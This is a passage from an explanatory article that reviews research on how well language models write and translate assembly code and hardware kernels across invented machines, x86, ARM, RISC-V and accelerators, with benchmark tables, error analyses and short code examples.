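| Game | First attempts the parser rejected | Solved at first attempt | Solved within five attempts | Tasks solved by Gemma |
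|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIC-1 | 88.7% | 2.3% | 7.8% | 13 of 31 |
| Human Resource Machine | 72.2% | 15.1% | 30.6% | 32 of 36 |
| TIS-100 | 48.1% | 6.1% | 14.3% | 3 of 7 |
| MHRD | 41.0% | 31.3% | 58.9% | 8 of 8 |
| BOX-256 | 81.4% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 10 |

Gemma's total is probably too high. In an appendix, Pola and colleagues report three further runs of Gemma on every game except BOX-256. In these runs, Gemma solved an average of 2.7 tasks in SIC-1 instead of 13, while its scores in the other games hardly changed. The runs suggest that its usual total is about 45.

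Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before the program, solved 31.9% of the tasks as a group. Code-specialised models solved 13.4% and general-purpose ones 9.8%. Without Gemma, the reasoning group's average falls to 26.1%. The groups also differ in size and training, so a fairer comparison is between Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, which Microsoft made by training Phi-4 further. Phi-4 solved six tasks and Phi-4-Reasoning solved 24.

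That difference appeared only after retries. On the first attempt, Phi-4-Reasoning solved one task and Phi-4 solved three. Across all models, retries roughly doubled the number of solved tasks, from 127 to 268 out of 1,288. As with GPT-5 in Idris, the experiment did not include five attempts without error messages, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the feedback.

### What the parser rejected

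The parser rejected nearly nine in ten first attempts at SIC-1 code. This is odd because SIC-1 has only two kinds of statement, `subleq` and `.data`, which leaves very little syntax to get wrong.

Some of the rejected answers weren't programs. When Gemma was asked to draw a rectangle in BOX-256, the parser stopped at the first line and reported `THINK` as an unknown instruction, because the evaluation had treated the model's reasoning as code.

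The settings may have made this common. Pola and colleagues limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model working on a hard puzzle. If the model ran out of tokens before it reached the program, the evaluation could fall back on parsing the raw text, which would almost certainly produce a parse error. This could explain why Phi-4-Reasoning went from solving no Human Resource Machine tasks to solving 20, if the error message led it to produce less reasoning and answer in the right format. The published counts don't separate such failures from real syntax errors.

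### The gap between plan and program

Pola and colleagues wanted to know whether the models failed to find a method or failed to write it down. They had GPT-5.5 read the last attempt at each unsolved task and give two scores from 0 to 3, one for the plan in the model's reasoning ($P$) and one for the program ($I$, for implementation). The reasoning-execution gap is the difference:

$$G = P - I$$

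One TIS-100 task, for example, is to read two numbers, A and B, and output both A − B and B − A. Codestral planned to send A to the processor that receives B and do both subtractions there. GPT-5.5 gave this plan a score of 2, but the program contained a jump to a label that didn't exist, so it never ran and scored 0, a gap of 2.

Solved tasks automatically score 3 for both, so they add nothing to the gap. Solving more of a game's tasks therefore lowers its average gap. The last column below corrects for this by dividing the total gap by the number of unsolved tasks.

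| Game | Plan | Program | Gap | Gap on unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOX-256 | 1.44 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SIC-1 | 1.71 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| TIS-100 | 1.97 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Human Resource Machine | 2.07 | 1.26 | 0.81 | 1.16 |
| MHRD | 2.60 | 2.54 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

In four of the games, the plan in a failed attempt typically scored about one point higher than the program. This suggests that models often work out roughly what to do but can't write it in the machine's instructions. In an older, informal test, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a made-up assembly language to OpenAI's o3-mini and asked for the first 20 prime numbers. Both of its programs used a sensible method but failed. They also used a register to hold a memory address, which Carlini's description doesn't clearly allow, so the failures may be partly due to the description.

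The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a program scores zero if the parser rejects it or if it contains reasoning text. A correct plan followed by a badly formatted answer therefore produces the same gap as a correct plan that the model couldn't turn into instructions.

The average scores for SIC-1 may be misleading. The six reasoning models solved 25 tasks in total and the six code-specialised models solved seven, yet the reasoning models have lower averages for both plans (1.28 against 2.03) and programs (0.66 against 0.99). Cut-off answers would produce this pattern, since GPT-5.5 would be scoring unfinished plans and text that isn't code. This possibility also makes the reasoning models' smaller average gap (0.56 against 1.02, leaving out MHRD) hard to interpret.

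Some of GPT-5.5's scores are also debatable. One MHRD task is a multiplexer, a circuit that outputs its first input if a selector is 0 and its second input if the selector is 1. Codestral proposed the textbook method, which is to AND the first input with the inverted selector, AND the second with the selector, and OR the results. Its circuit got five of the eight cases right, and moving one wire would fix the other three. The scoring rules allow 2 points for a program with a localised bug, but GPT-5.5 gave both the plan and the circuit 1 point, so it recorded no gap between them. On a SIC-1 task, it gave 2 points to a plan that started from the false belief that a program can't write directly to `@OUT`.

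The near-zero gap in MHRD may arise because a plan that specifies which gate feeds which is almost a finished circuit. The manual also helped, because it explains how to build NOT, AND, OR and XOR from NAND gates, which covers four of the eight tasks.

### How much was really new

Other manuals also contain solutions to some of the easy tasks. The SIC-1 manual includes a recipe for adding two stored numbers, so although the benchmark's abstract describes deriving arithmetic from a single instruction, a model only had to adapt the recipe for addition. The Human Resource Machine manual illustrates labels with a three-instruction loop that copies every input to the output, which is a complete solution to the second task.

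Models may also have seen solutions in training. jaredkrinke has kept the code for SIC-1 on GitHub since March 2019, and the addition program appears on the repository's front page. *Human Resource Machine solutions* (atesgoral, 2015) collects players' programs as text files, and *Human Resource Machine Solutions* (clandrew) covers every level under the benchmark's task names. GitHub classes atesgoral's collection as assembly, so a few of these programs may be in the assembly portion of public training corpora. But 72% of first attempts failed at the parser, and we would expect a lower rate if models had memorised many of these programs, unless most of the failures were formatting errors.

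Running the models without the manual would have shown how much they already knew. *ISA-Bench* has no such test, but *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes one for FORM, a language that physicists use for very long algebraic formulas. On 100 exercises that depend on FORM's own idioms, no model wrote a valid program without documentation, not even the largest, which had 756 billion parameters. On 32 problems that were more self-contained, the best model still completed 46.9%. The choice of tasks can therefore make the same language look completely unknown or half known. Renaming the instructions of the five games, or reversing their operands, would also show what models take from the manual and what they remember.

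### Larger models on invented machines

Pola and colleagues tested no frontier model, and 32 billion parameters is small by the standards of late 2026. The best evidence on a larger model comes from a hiring test at Anthropic, described in Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Applicants had two hours to speed up a program for an invented accelerator (a processor for heavy parallel calculation) that exists only as a simulator. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score any human had reached in that time, and that person had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

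Hume then looked for something further from the training data and wrote puzzles in the style of Zachtronics, the studio that made TIS-100, with a tiny instruction set and a score for using the fewest instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried. (The score rewards short programs, so this doesn't mean that it couldn't write a working one.)

Both machines were invented, so a new instruction set can't by itself explain the difference. But the accelerator resembles real chips, and engineers have written a great deal about speeding up programs on them. The puzzles reward tricks that hardly anyone uses elsewhere, such as storing information in the program's current position instead of in a register. Another replacement test, about rearranging data in memory, failed because Opus 4.5 solved it when it had more time to think. Hume's explanation is similar, that engineers on many platforms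 had already struggled with that problem and the model could draw on their experience.

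## Translating C into x86, ARM and RISC-V assembly, before and after training

Real instruction sets are easier to study than invented ones in one respect, because each has a compiler. Researchers can give a model any C function, ask for the assembly, and check the resulting program against the compiled version. They can also repeat the test for different types of processor, such as x86-64, ARM and RISC-V, an open instruction set from 2010. In commercial models' training data, x86-64 is probably the most common of the three and RISC-V the rarest. If scarcity is the main cause of failure, models should score highest on x86-64 and lowest on RISC-V.

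### Twenty functions on three processors

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, found a different order. Their benchmark, CompilerEval, has 20 short C functions for numerical work, such as multiplying matrices, rotating an image or filtering sound. The model translates each function into assembly, a script combines the assembly with a ready-made main program, and the attempt succeeds only if the program gives the right output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, did best of four models on x86, so the researchers also tested its assembly for ARM on a laptop and for RISC-V on a small board.

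| Processor | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| ARM (Apple M1 Max) | 35.0% |
| RISC-V (SpacemiT K1) | 32.3% |
| x86 (Intel Xeon) | 27.9% |

The researchers attribute this order to processor design. ARM and RISC-V have relatively simple instructions, whereas x86 has many complex ones, and the researchers think models have particular trouble with x86's registers and memory access.

The error counts are compatible with this. The four models made about 18,400 errors on x86, 88% of which prevented the program from running. The largest group, about 7,300, were faulty instructions. Claude's RISC-V programs were more likely to run than its x86 or ARM programs. But ARM and RISC-V need more instructions for the same function, and some answers were cut off, so the scores for these two may be slightly too low.

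Hints about common errors raised the average score by only 2.3 percentage points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 5 points higher than GPT-4o.

### An opposite order that rests on two programs

In *QiMeng-NeuComBack*, Fang, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave models LLVM IR instead of C, so the models only had to do the work of the compiler's back end. The harder part of their benchmark has 151 programs with complicated loops. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, correctly translated 69 of them into x86-64 assembly with up to two rounds of correction for each, and GPT-4o correctly translated three.

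Fang and colleagues then had DeepSeek-R1 improve its own prompt using 101 training programs. Whenever the model had corrected a faulty translation, it reviewed its attempts for the cause of the error and proposed a rule to add to the prompt. The researchers tested the finished prompt on 25 other programs.

| | x86-64 | ARM |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of correction allowed | 2 | 4 |
| Standard prompt | 11 of 25 (44%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
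| Learned prompt | 16 of 25 (64%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |

The paper's abstract gives 58% instead of 72% for the learned ARM prompt. But 58% of 25 programs would be 14.5, so the count of 18 is more likely to be right.

With the standard prompt, the model does better on x86-64 than on ARM, as the scarcity explanation predicts and contrary to CompilerEval. But the difference is only two programs, which could easily be chance. With the learned prompt, the model does better on ARM if the count of 18 is right, although the extra rounds of correction may have helped there.

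The learned rules are mostly small facts about notation and conventions. For example, local labels should start with `.L`, and calls to external functions need the suffix `@PLT`. One rule is to set the return register to zero in functions that return nothing, which is harmless but unnecessary. A prompt learned on the loop programs also raised the score on 200 ordinary C programs from 54.5% to 74.5%. Some of the failures therefore came from missing knowledge that fits on a page or two, like the grammar summary for Cangjie.

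### A larger comparison, with repairs

*LEGO-Compiler* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the three instruction sets on far more programs, using 1,996 of the more complex functions from ExeBench, a large collection of C functions with tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated each function and had up to five rounds to correct its translation, using assembler messages, crashes and failed tests as feedback. It succeeded on 94.3% of the functions in x86-64, 87.6% in ARM and 84.2% in RISC-V.

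We would expect this order if the model did worse on languages that were scarcer in its training data, and with so many functions it can't be chance. The researchers suggest that the model had seen less ARM and RISC-V assembly in training, but they also say they put less work into their prompts for these two.

The rounds of correction may explain why CompilerEval's results were different. Most of its failures were programs that the assembler rejected, and an assembler's error messages identify the faulty line. If x86's disadvantage comes mainly from errors of this kind, correction would remove much of it, and the model's greater knowledge of x86 could then improve its results. x86 might cause more of these errors because it has two notations with opposite operand orders. Copying `rbx` to `rax` is `mov rax, rbx` in one and `movq %rbx, %rax` in the other, and a program that mixes them won't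 assemble. This explanation is only a guess, because nobody has run the same functions with and without correction on all three processors.

Accuracy varies much more with the test conditions than with the processor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly translated 92.4% of a random sample of 2,000 ExeBench functions into x86-64, compared with 27.9% in CompilerEval. The two tests used different functions, and in the ExeBench test the model had a worked example in its prompt and five rounds of correction. The largest gap between processors in either study is 10 percentage points.

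The conflict shows that comparing processors is a poor way to test the scarcity explanation, not that the explanation is wrong. Processors differ in design as well as in the amount of public code, and the two differences can have opposite effects. A better test keeps the processor the same and changes the model's training data.

### One wrong register

Many of the remaining errors are in code that assembles without complaint. The calling convention is a common source. Suppose a model translates the array function `total` again, but collects the sum in `rbx` instead of `rax`:

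```
total:
    xor  ebx, ebx              # s = 0
    xor  ecx, ecx              # i = 0
next:
    cmp  rcx, rsi
    jge  done
    add  rbx, [rdi + rcx*8]    # s += a[i]
    inc  rcx
    jmp  next
done:
    mov  rax, rbx              # return s
    ret
```

The function returns the right sum. However, the convention on Linux and macOS allows a function to overwrite `rax` and `rcx` but requires it to leave `rbx` as it was. A caller may therefore keep a value there:

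```
    mov  rbx, 100
    call total
    add  rax, rbx              # sum + 100
```

If the array holds 1, 2 and 3, the result should be 106. But `total` replaces the 100 in `rbx` with 6, so the program computes 6 + 6 and gets 12. Adding `push rbx` as the function's first instruction and `pop rbx` just before `ret` fixes this by saving and restoring the old value.

No line of `total` is wrong on its own, and a test that checks only its return value would pass. The function could work in one program and fail in another, depending on whether the caller uses `rbx`. C programmers don't have to think about this because the compiler follows the calling convention.

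A model also can't reuse one processor's convention on another. *No More Translation at Runtime* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates x86-64 programs for ARM and had to handle this difference. x86-64 has separate registers for the first argument and the result, while ARM uses `x0` for both. The correct x86-64 version of `total` collects the sum in the result register from the start. A model that did the same on ARM would overwrite the address of the array.

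### How errors add up with length

Assembly splits a program into many small steps, and one wrong step can ruin the result. Suppose a model gets each instruction right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that all $n$ instructions of a program are right is then

$$P = p^n$$

With a per-instruction accuracy of $p = 0.999$, a model gets a program of 100 instructions entirely right 90% of the time, but a program of 1,000 instructions only 37% of the time. Keeping the same success rate on a program ten times as long requires an error rate ten times as low, so the model would need 99.99% accuracy per instruction to get the longer program right 90% of the time.

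Real errors tend to cluster. A model that misunderstands the calling convention will repeat the mistake in every function of one program, but may make no mistakes in another. This raises the share of long programs that are completely right at a given average accuracy. Suppose the model makes no errors in half of all programs and gets 99.8% of instructions right in the other half. Its average accuracy is 99.9%, and 57% of programs with 1,000 instructions would be completely right, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

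A longer function can also make each instruction harder to get right, because there are more labels, memory positions and registers in use to track. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe models losing track of which part of the C code they are translating. Even the most advanced models they tried could not directly translate one C function of about 200 lines from CoreMark, a standard processor benchmark. The assembly typically has three to six times as many tokens as the C code, so the translation of a long function can also exceed the model's output limit.

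If a model has a 37% chance of translating a 1,000-instruction program correctly, testing the result and allowing up to five attempts raises the chance of success to 90%. If the program is instead split into ten pieces of 100 instructions, each tested separately with up to five attempts, all ten will be right more than 99.9% of the time. Both results assume that the attempts are independent and that the tests catch every error. A model that repeats the same misunderstanding will do worse, and one that learns from error messages may do better.

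LEGO-Compiler uses this kind of splitting. The model first gives every variable a unique name and a fixed position in memory, so that the pieces will fit together. It then divides the function at loops and branches, translates each piece and joins the results. With this method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the ExeBench sample rose from 92.4% to 99.2%. LEGO-Compiler also tested 40 much harder programs from a random generator used to find compiler bugs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on four of them when it translated them directly and on 25 when it split them.

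Liu and colleagues split programs into much smaller pieces. Their system starts a new piece whenever an instruction would overwrite a register that the current piece has already written. GPT-4 translates each piece from x86-64 to ARM, and a mathematical solver checks whether the two versions give the same results for every possible input, rather than only for a set of test inputs. If the results differ, the system gives GPT-4 the difference and has it try again, up to five times.

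How much a model needs feedback depends on the model and the task. *IntrinTrans* (2025) describes a system for translating 50 functions from ARM's vector operations to RISC-V's, with up to ten rounds of feedback. The functions are in C, but each operation corresponds closely to a processor instruction. The pass rate ranged from 47% to 100% depending on the language model, compared with 52% for a conventional rule-based translator. Models often solved the simple functions without correction and needed it mainly for the complex ones.

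### Paired code without limit

A compiler can turn any C program into assembly for any processor it supports, so researchers can make as many pairs of matching assembly programs as they like. Heakl, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Guess*, used such pairs to train models that translate x86 assembly into ARM or RISC-V assembly. Such a translator would be useful for old programs whose source code has been lost.

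The researchers collected about 1.3 million C and C++ programs, most of them from a public set of a million functions that compile without further files. They compiled each program for x86 and for the target processors, once without optimisation and once at a high optimisation level. They then trained small open models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, on the pairs of x86 and target assembly, and tested the models on C versions of the 164 HumanEval exercises and on BringUpBench, a set of 65 complete programs.

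| Target and test | Trained model (1.5B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ARMv8, exercises, unoptimised | 99.4% | 10.3% |
| ARMv8, exercises, optimised | 45.1% | 4.2% |
| RISC-V, exercises | 89.6% | 7.6% |
| ARMv8, complete programs, unoptimised | 49.2% | 1.5% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved none of the ARM exercises before training and 93.9% after training on a million pairs. Accuracy rose only another 5.5 points with the combination of more data, a longer context window, a tokenizer that treats register names as single units and a better search for the most likely answer. The instruction set and the tests stayed the same, so the improvement is strong evidence that the untrained model failed mainly because it had seen too few examples of the task.

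The score on unoptimised code is weaker evidence about writing assembly in general. Without optimisation, a compiler translates each statement separately and keeps most variables in memory, so the x86 and ARM versions match almost piece by piece. Optimisation moves values into registers, combines instructions and reorders them. The model scored less than half as high on optimised code, even though its training data included optimised pairs too.

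RISC-V was also harder to learn than ARMv8. If both models saw about the same amount of data, a shortage of data in this training can't explain the difference. Heakl and colleagues measured how similar each target assembly is to x86 and found 40% for ARMv8, 25% for an older version of ARM and 21% for RISC-V. Accuracy fell in the same order, from 99.4% to 93.7% to 89.6%. Three instruction sets are too few to establish a rule, and the base model may have known ARM better before this training.

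The simple formula for length predicts far too high a score for the complete programs, whose ARM assembly is on average 8.8 times as long as that of the exercises. If length were the only difference, we would expect a score of about 95% ($0.9939^{8.8}$), but the model scored 49.2%. Twelve of the 65 programs were too long for the model's context window, but even without them the score would be only about 60%. The model made hardly any syntax errors. The researchers list 13 programs with mixed-up registers and 13 with errors in the use of the stack or other memory. Avoiding both kinds of error requires keeping track of state.

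The guarantee in the paper's title refers only to a set of tests that run nearly every line of the code. A translation could pass them all and still fail on another input.

### Rewards for faster code

Copying a compiler's output can't teach a model to do better than the compiler. In *SuperCoder*, a revised version of their study of reinforcement learning for assembly, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) therefore rewarded a model for producing faster assembly. They used 8,072 C programs from programming contests, 7,872 for training and 200 for testing. The model was given each C program with the assembly that the GCC compiler produces at `-O3`, its highest standard optimisation level, and had to return a faster version of that assembly.

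The study used the stricter of its two scoring rules, which rewards the speedup only if every test passes. The model therefore earns about 1 if it returns GCC's assembly unchanged, which gives it a safe starting point. In the study's first version, this rule led to a speedup of 1.47, compared with 1.38 for the rule that gave partial credit.

Training raised the share of programs that passed all tests from 61.4% to 95.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the average speedup over GCC from 1.10× to 1.46×. The first version of the study reported 96.0% and 1.47×. Among the models without this training, Claude Opus 4 had the highest average speedup, 1.43×, and passed the tests on 51.5% of the programs.

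Those two speedups are close although the pass rates are far apart, because Wei and colleagues count a failed or slower program as 1. A user could always keep GCC's version. We can use this to estimate the speedup $s$ of the correct programs alone. For Claude:

$$0.485 \times 1 + 0.515 \times s = 1.43, \quad \text{so } s \approx 1.83$$

The same calculation gives about 1.48 for the trained model. Claude's correct programs were therefore faster on average, and the smaller trained model caught up by being correct much more often. This doesn't prove that Claude was better at optimising, because the two may have succeeded on different programs. Training seems to have improved the smaller model's reliability more than its ability to optimise.

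In one example, a C function uses a loop to count the 1s in a binary number. GCC kept the loop because it has no rule for this pattern. A language model replaced the loop with `popcnt`, a single x86 instruction that does the same count. To do this, the model had to recognise the purpose of the code.

In another test, Wei and colleagues gave the model only the C program, without GCC's assembly. The table shows the share of programs that passed all tests in the first version of the study.

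| Model | C and GCC's assembly | C only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.5% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.0% | 4.5% |
| LLM Compiler 13B (Meta) | 59.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after training | 96.0% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning had taught the model to edit x86 assembly, but when it had to write the assembly itself, none of its programs compiled.

Meta built LLM Compiler by further training Code Llama, its earlier code model, on far more compiler IR and assembly than an ordinary model sees. With GCC's assembly in the prompt, the larger LLM Compiler passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and reached an average speedup of 1.34. With only the C program, it passed the tests on one program in 200, so the extra training was not enough to make it write correct assembly reliably. The form of the request may be part of the reason, since Meta designed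 the model for specific compiler tasks.

A model given GCC's assembly in its prompt can pass the tests by copying it, so these scores also need careful interpretation. GPT-4o changed more than it could handle. In the first version of the study, 81% of its programs compiled but only 5% passed the tests. DeepSeek-R1 did best in NeuComBack, but none of its programs compiled here. It clearly could write x86-64 assembly, so its score of zero probably reflects the format or length of its answers.

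### Which assembly is scarce

Wei and colleagues write that large, high-quality collections of assembly are scarce, yet they make one with GCC. This is consistent if the scarce kind is assembly paired with what a person intended it to do, since a compiler can generate assembly on its own.

Anyone with a compiler can produce plenty of assembly. Heakl and colleagues got about 21 billion tokens of training data from 1.3 million programs, more text than the assembly in StarCoder2's training set. But compiler output contains few clues about why the code does what it does. The variable names and comments are gone, a loop starts at a label such as `.L3`, and a number such as 8 could be the size of an array element or a value from the original program. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, these features make compiler output hard for models to learn from.

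Models can still learn to translate C into assembly. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) lists attempts since 2021 to train models to translate C into x86 assembly, including llm-x86 in 2024. The best trained system that Zhang, Zhao and their co-authors compare with their own is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which reached 91.7% on ExeBench. DeepSeek-V3 reached 91.6% on the same kind of test without special training, although it had five rounds of correction.

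Researchers can also create much of the missing data on what assembly code is meant to do. Public code contains many C functions with comments that describe them, and compiling one of these functions gives assembly to pair with its comment. Reinforcement learning doesn't even need the example assembly, because a description, tests and a timer are enough to score an answer. None of the studies here trained a model to write assembly from a description in this way, so we don't know how well it would work.

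A compiler can't supply the assembly that people wrote by hand because C wasn't good enough. Examples are the first instructions that run when a computer starts, code that switches between programs, and encryption routines that must take the same time for every key. The useful record of such code includes both the assembly and the programmer's reasons, and it can't be generated from C. A new processor may also lack a good compiler, a problem that also arises with fast code for scarce processors.

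Scarce training data explains the poor translation results well, since training on more pairs raised a model from zero to over 90%. The explanation is weaker for optimised code and longer programs, where the trained model still made errors in tracking registers and memory despite having plenty of examples.

### Agents that write the compiler instead

Nearly all the scores so far come from models released in 2024 and 2025, most of which had to write the assembly themselves with at most a few corrections. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic gave newer models the much larger task of writing a program to produce the assembly. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for two weeks on a C compiler written in Rust. They had no internet access, and the project cost just under $20,000.

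The resulting compiler is 100,000 lines long and can build a working version of the Linux operating system for x86, ARM and RISC-V. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first whose compiler passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile large real projects.

A compiler is a much larger version of the Python programs that agents used to generate Brainfuck. If it saves `rbx` correctly, it does so in every function it translates, so the chance of an error no longer grows with each instruction. A bug in the compiler appears wherever the same pattern occurs, so it is easier to find, and one correction fixes every case.

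The agents still needed good feedback to find the bugs. When they began to compile Linux, they all hit the same error and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system didn't work, the error had to involve that selection, and the script could narrow it down further. This let the agents work on different bugs at the same time, but it required a correct compiler to exist already.

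Even with all its optimisations on, the agents' compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off. It also can't produce compact enough code for the 16-bit mode in which x86 computers start. The code took up more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32, so the agents used GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the compiler's limitations but did not fully succeed, because new features and fixes often broke something else.

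Carlini's experiment shows that a 2026 model knows the instructions and conventions of all three processors well enough to write them down as general rules. The low scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are therefore best read as showing what a 2024 model could do in single attempts. The experiment didn't measure how many of CompilerEval's 20 functions Opus 4.6 would translate correctly if it wrote the assembly itself.

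Other researchers leave the translation to an existing compiler and use models only to improve the code. In *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026), the LLVM compiler converts C into IR and IR into x86 assembly, while separate agents may rewrite the program at each of the three levels and another agent tests the result. Liu and colleagues' translator also relies less on its language model over time. Once the solver has confirmed a translation, the system replaces the registers and numbers with placeholders and stores it as a rule. When similar code turns up, the system applies the rule without calling GPT-4.

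## Fast code for processors with few public examples

A program can run correctly on a processor but much more slowly than the processor allows. This matters most for kernels, the short routines that do the heavy arithmetic in scientific programs and neural networks, such as matrix multiplication. Compilers alone don't make kernels fast. In *KernelShift*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) compiled plain C++ kernels at a high optimisation level for an ARM server chip and compared them with tuned versions from four software libraries. The compiled code averaged between 3.5% and 47% of the tuned code's speed, depending on the library.

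### One loop on two processors

This C loop multiplies every number in one array by `a` and adds the result to another array:

```c
for (long i = 0; i < n; i++)
    y[i] += a * x[i];
```

Most processors have vector instructions, which do the same calculation on several numbers at once. C programmers usually reach them through intrinsics, functions that each correspond to roughly one instruction. On x86-64 processors with the AVX2 extension, a vector holds 256 bits, or eight 32-bit numbers:

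```c
__m256 va = _mm256_set1_ps(a);
long i = 0;
for (; i + 8 <= n; i += 8) {
    __m256 vx = _mm256_loadu_ps(x + i);
    __m256 vy = _mm256_loadu_ps(y + i);
    _mm256_storeu_ps(y + i, _mm256_fmadd_ps(va, vx, vy));
}
for (; i < n; i++)
    y[i] += a * x[i];
```

If `n` is 20, the first loop handles 16 numbers in two passes, and the second handles the last four one at a time.

SVE, a newer vector extension for ARM, leaves the width of a vector to the chip's designer, so the program has to ask for it:

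```c
for (long i = 0; i < n; i += svcntw()) {
    svbool_t p = svwhilelt_b32(i, n);
    svfloat32_t vx = svld1(p, x + i);
    svfloat32_t vy = svld1(p, y + i);
    svst1(p, y + i, svmla_x(p, vy, vx, a));
}
```

`svcntw` returns how many 32-bit numbers fit in a vector, and the mask `p` switches off positions beyond the end of the array. Processing 20 numbers takes three passes with 256-bit vectors and five with 128-bit vectors. The second loop is gone, and all the intrinsics have different names.

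The loop uses each number only once, so memory speed limits both versions when the arrays are long. Matrix multiplication uses each number many times, so a fast version works on blocks small enough to stay in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor core. The best block size differs between chips. Some chips also have special instructions for matrix multiplication. ARM's matrix extension, SME, can multiply every number in one vector by every number in another and add the products to a square of storage called a tile. A programmer has to reorganise the whole calculation around tiles to use it.

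The processor of China's Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer requires bigger changes. It has four groups of cores, each with one managing core and 64 computing cores. Even for the simple loop above, the code has to divide the arrays among the computing cores, copy each core's share into that core's own small memory, and copy the results back.

Chip makers sell or give away libraries of kernels tuned for their own hardware. These libraries are the standard for judging the code a model writes, but the model can't always learn from their source code, because some libraries, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, are closed source.

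### Nine models on x86-64, Kunpeng and Sunway

In *CodegenBench*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba on x86-64, Sunway and Kunpeng, Huawei's ARM server processor. One set of tasks has 106 routines from BLAS, the standard interface for linear algebra, on x86-64 and Kunpeng. The other has 20 kernels, each used on both Kunpeng and Sunway. The models wrote five programs for each task without being able to run them. The table shows pass@1.

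| Model | BLAS, x86-64 | BLAS, Kunpeng | 20 kernels, Kunpeng | 20 kernels, Sunway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 76% | 64% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 61% | 49% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 67% | 58% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48% | 11% | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 22% | 14% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 40% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
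| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 28% | 6% | 5% | 0% |

Scores are lowest on Sunway, averaging 13%, compared with 25% for the same kernels on Kunpeng. The two Opus models' BLAS routines were about as correct for Kunpeng as for x86-64, although Li and colleagues write that all the models did substantially worse on Kunpeng.

On Sunway, Opus 4.7 attempted each of 20 kernels five times. It solved ten of them almost every time, with 48 correct programs out of 50, and never solved the other ten. More independent attempts would probably not have helped much.

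The speed results need more care because the references differ.

| Tasks | Reference | Correct programs faster than the reference |
|---|---|---|
| BLAS, x86-64 | OpenBLAS, a tuned open library | 46–62% |
| BLAS, Kunpeng | kblas, a tuned library for Kunpeng | 20–39% |
| 20 kernels, Kunpeng | Unoptimised code | 64–93% |
| 20 kernels, Sunway | Unoptimised code | 90–100% |

The ranges cover the models with at least one correct program. The high scores on Sunway mean little, since any program that uses the computing cores should easily beat plain code. Some correct routines for complex numbers took more than ten times as long as kblas.

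The failures Li and colleagues describe in detail are invented SVE intrinsics. DeepSeek V4 Pro called `svcmul_f64_z`, which follows the naming rules (`f64` for 64-bit numbers, `z` for setting masked positions to zero) but doesn't exist. Opus 4.6 wrote `svst1_scatter_index_f64`, leaving out the index type that full names include, as in `svst1_scatter_s32index_f32`. Models made more errors on longer programs and were most reliable on those under 50 lines.

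Li and colleagues contradict themselves about why scores on Sunway are low. They write in their results that Sunway has extensive public documentation but lacks code examples, and in their conclusion that it has the least of both. Their experiment can't identify the cause, because Sunway's unusual design could also explain the low scores.

### New accelerators, with and without feedback

Neural networks mostly run on accelerators, and programmers have been publishing code in CUDA, the language for NVIDIA accelerators, for almost two decades. In *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks in CUDA and in Ascend C, the language for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. With four attempts at each task, GPT-5.2 solved 92% of the single operations in CUDA and 14% in Ascend C. On combinations of several operations, it solved 90% in CUDA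 and 2% in Ascend C.

They then allowed 30 attempts per task in Ascend C, with different kinds of help.

| Help for GPT-5.2 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None, independent attempts | 11% |
| Error messages and test results | 22% |
| Codex, an agent with a shell and files | 46% |
| Feedback and a memory shared between tasks | 83% |

The memory starts with templates for Ascend C's functions, collects programs and errors from every task, and records which entries have helped. When DeepSeek-V3.2 received the memory that GPT-5.2 had built, without any entries from the test tasks, its score on 50 tasks rose from 6% to 58%. Zheng and colleagues conclude from the first comparison that models rely on memorised patterns and don't learn to program new hardware. Their later results suggest otherwise, since GPT-5.2 reached 83% without any change to its parameters.

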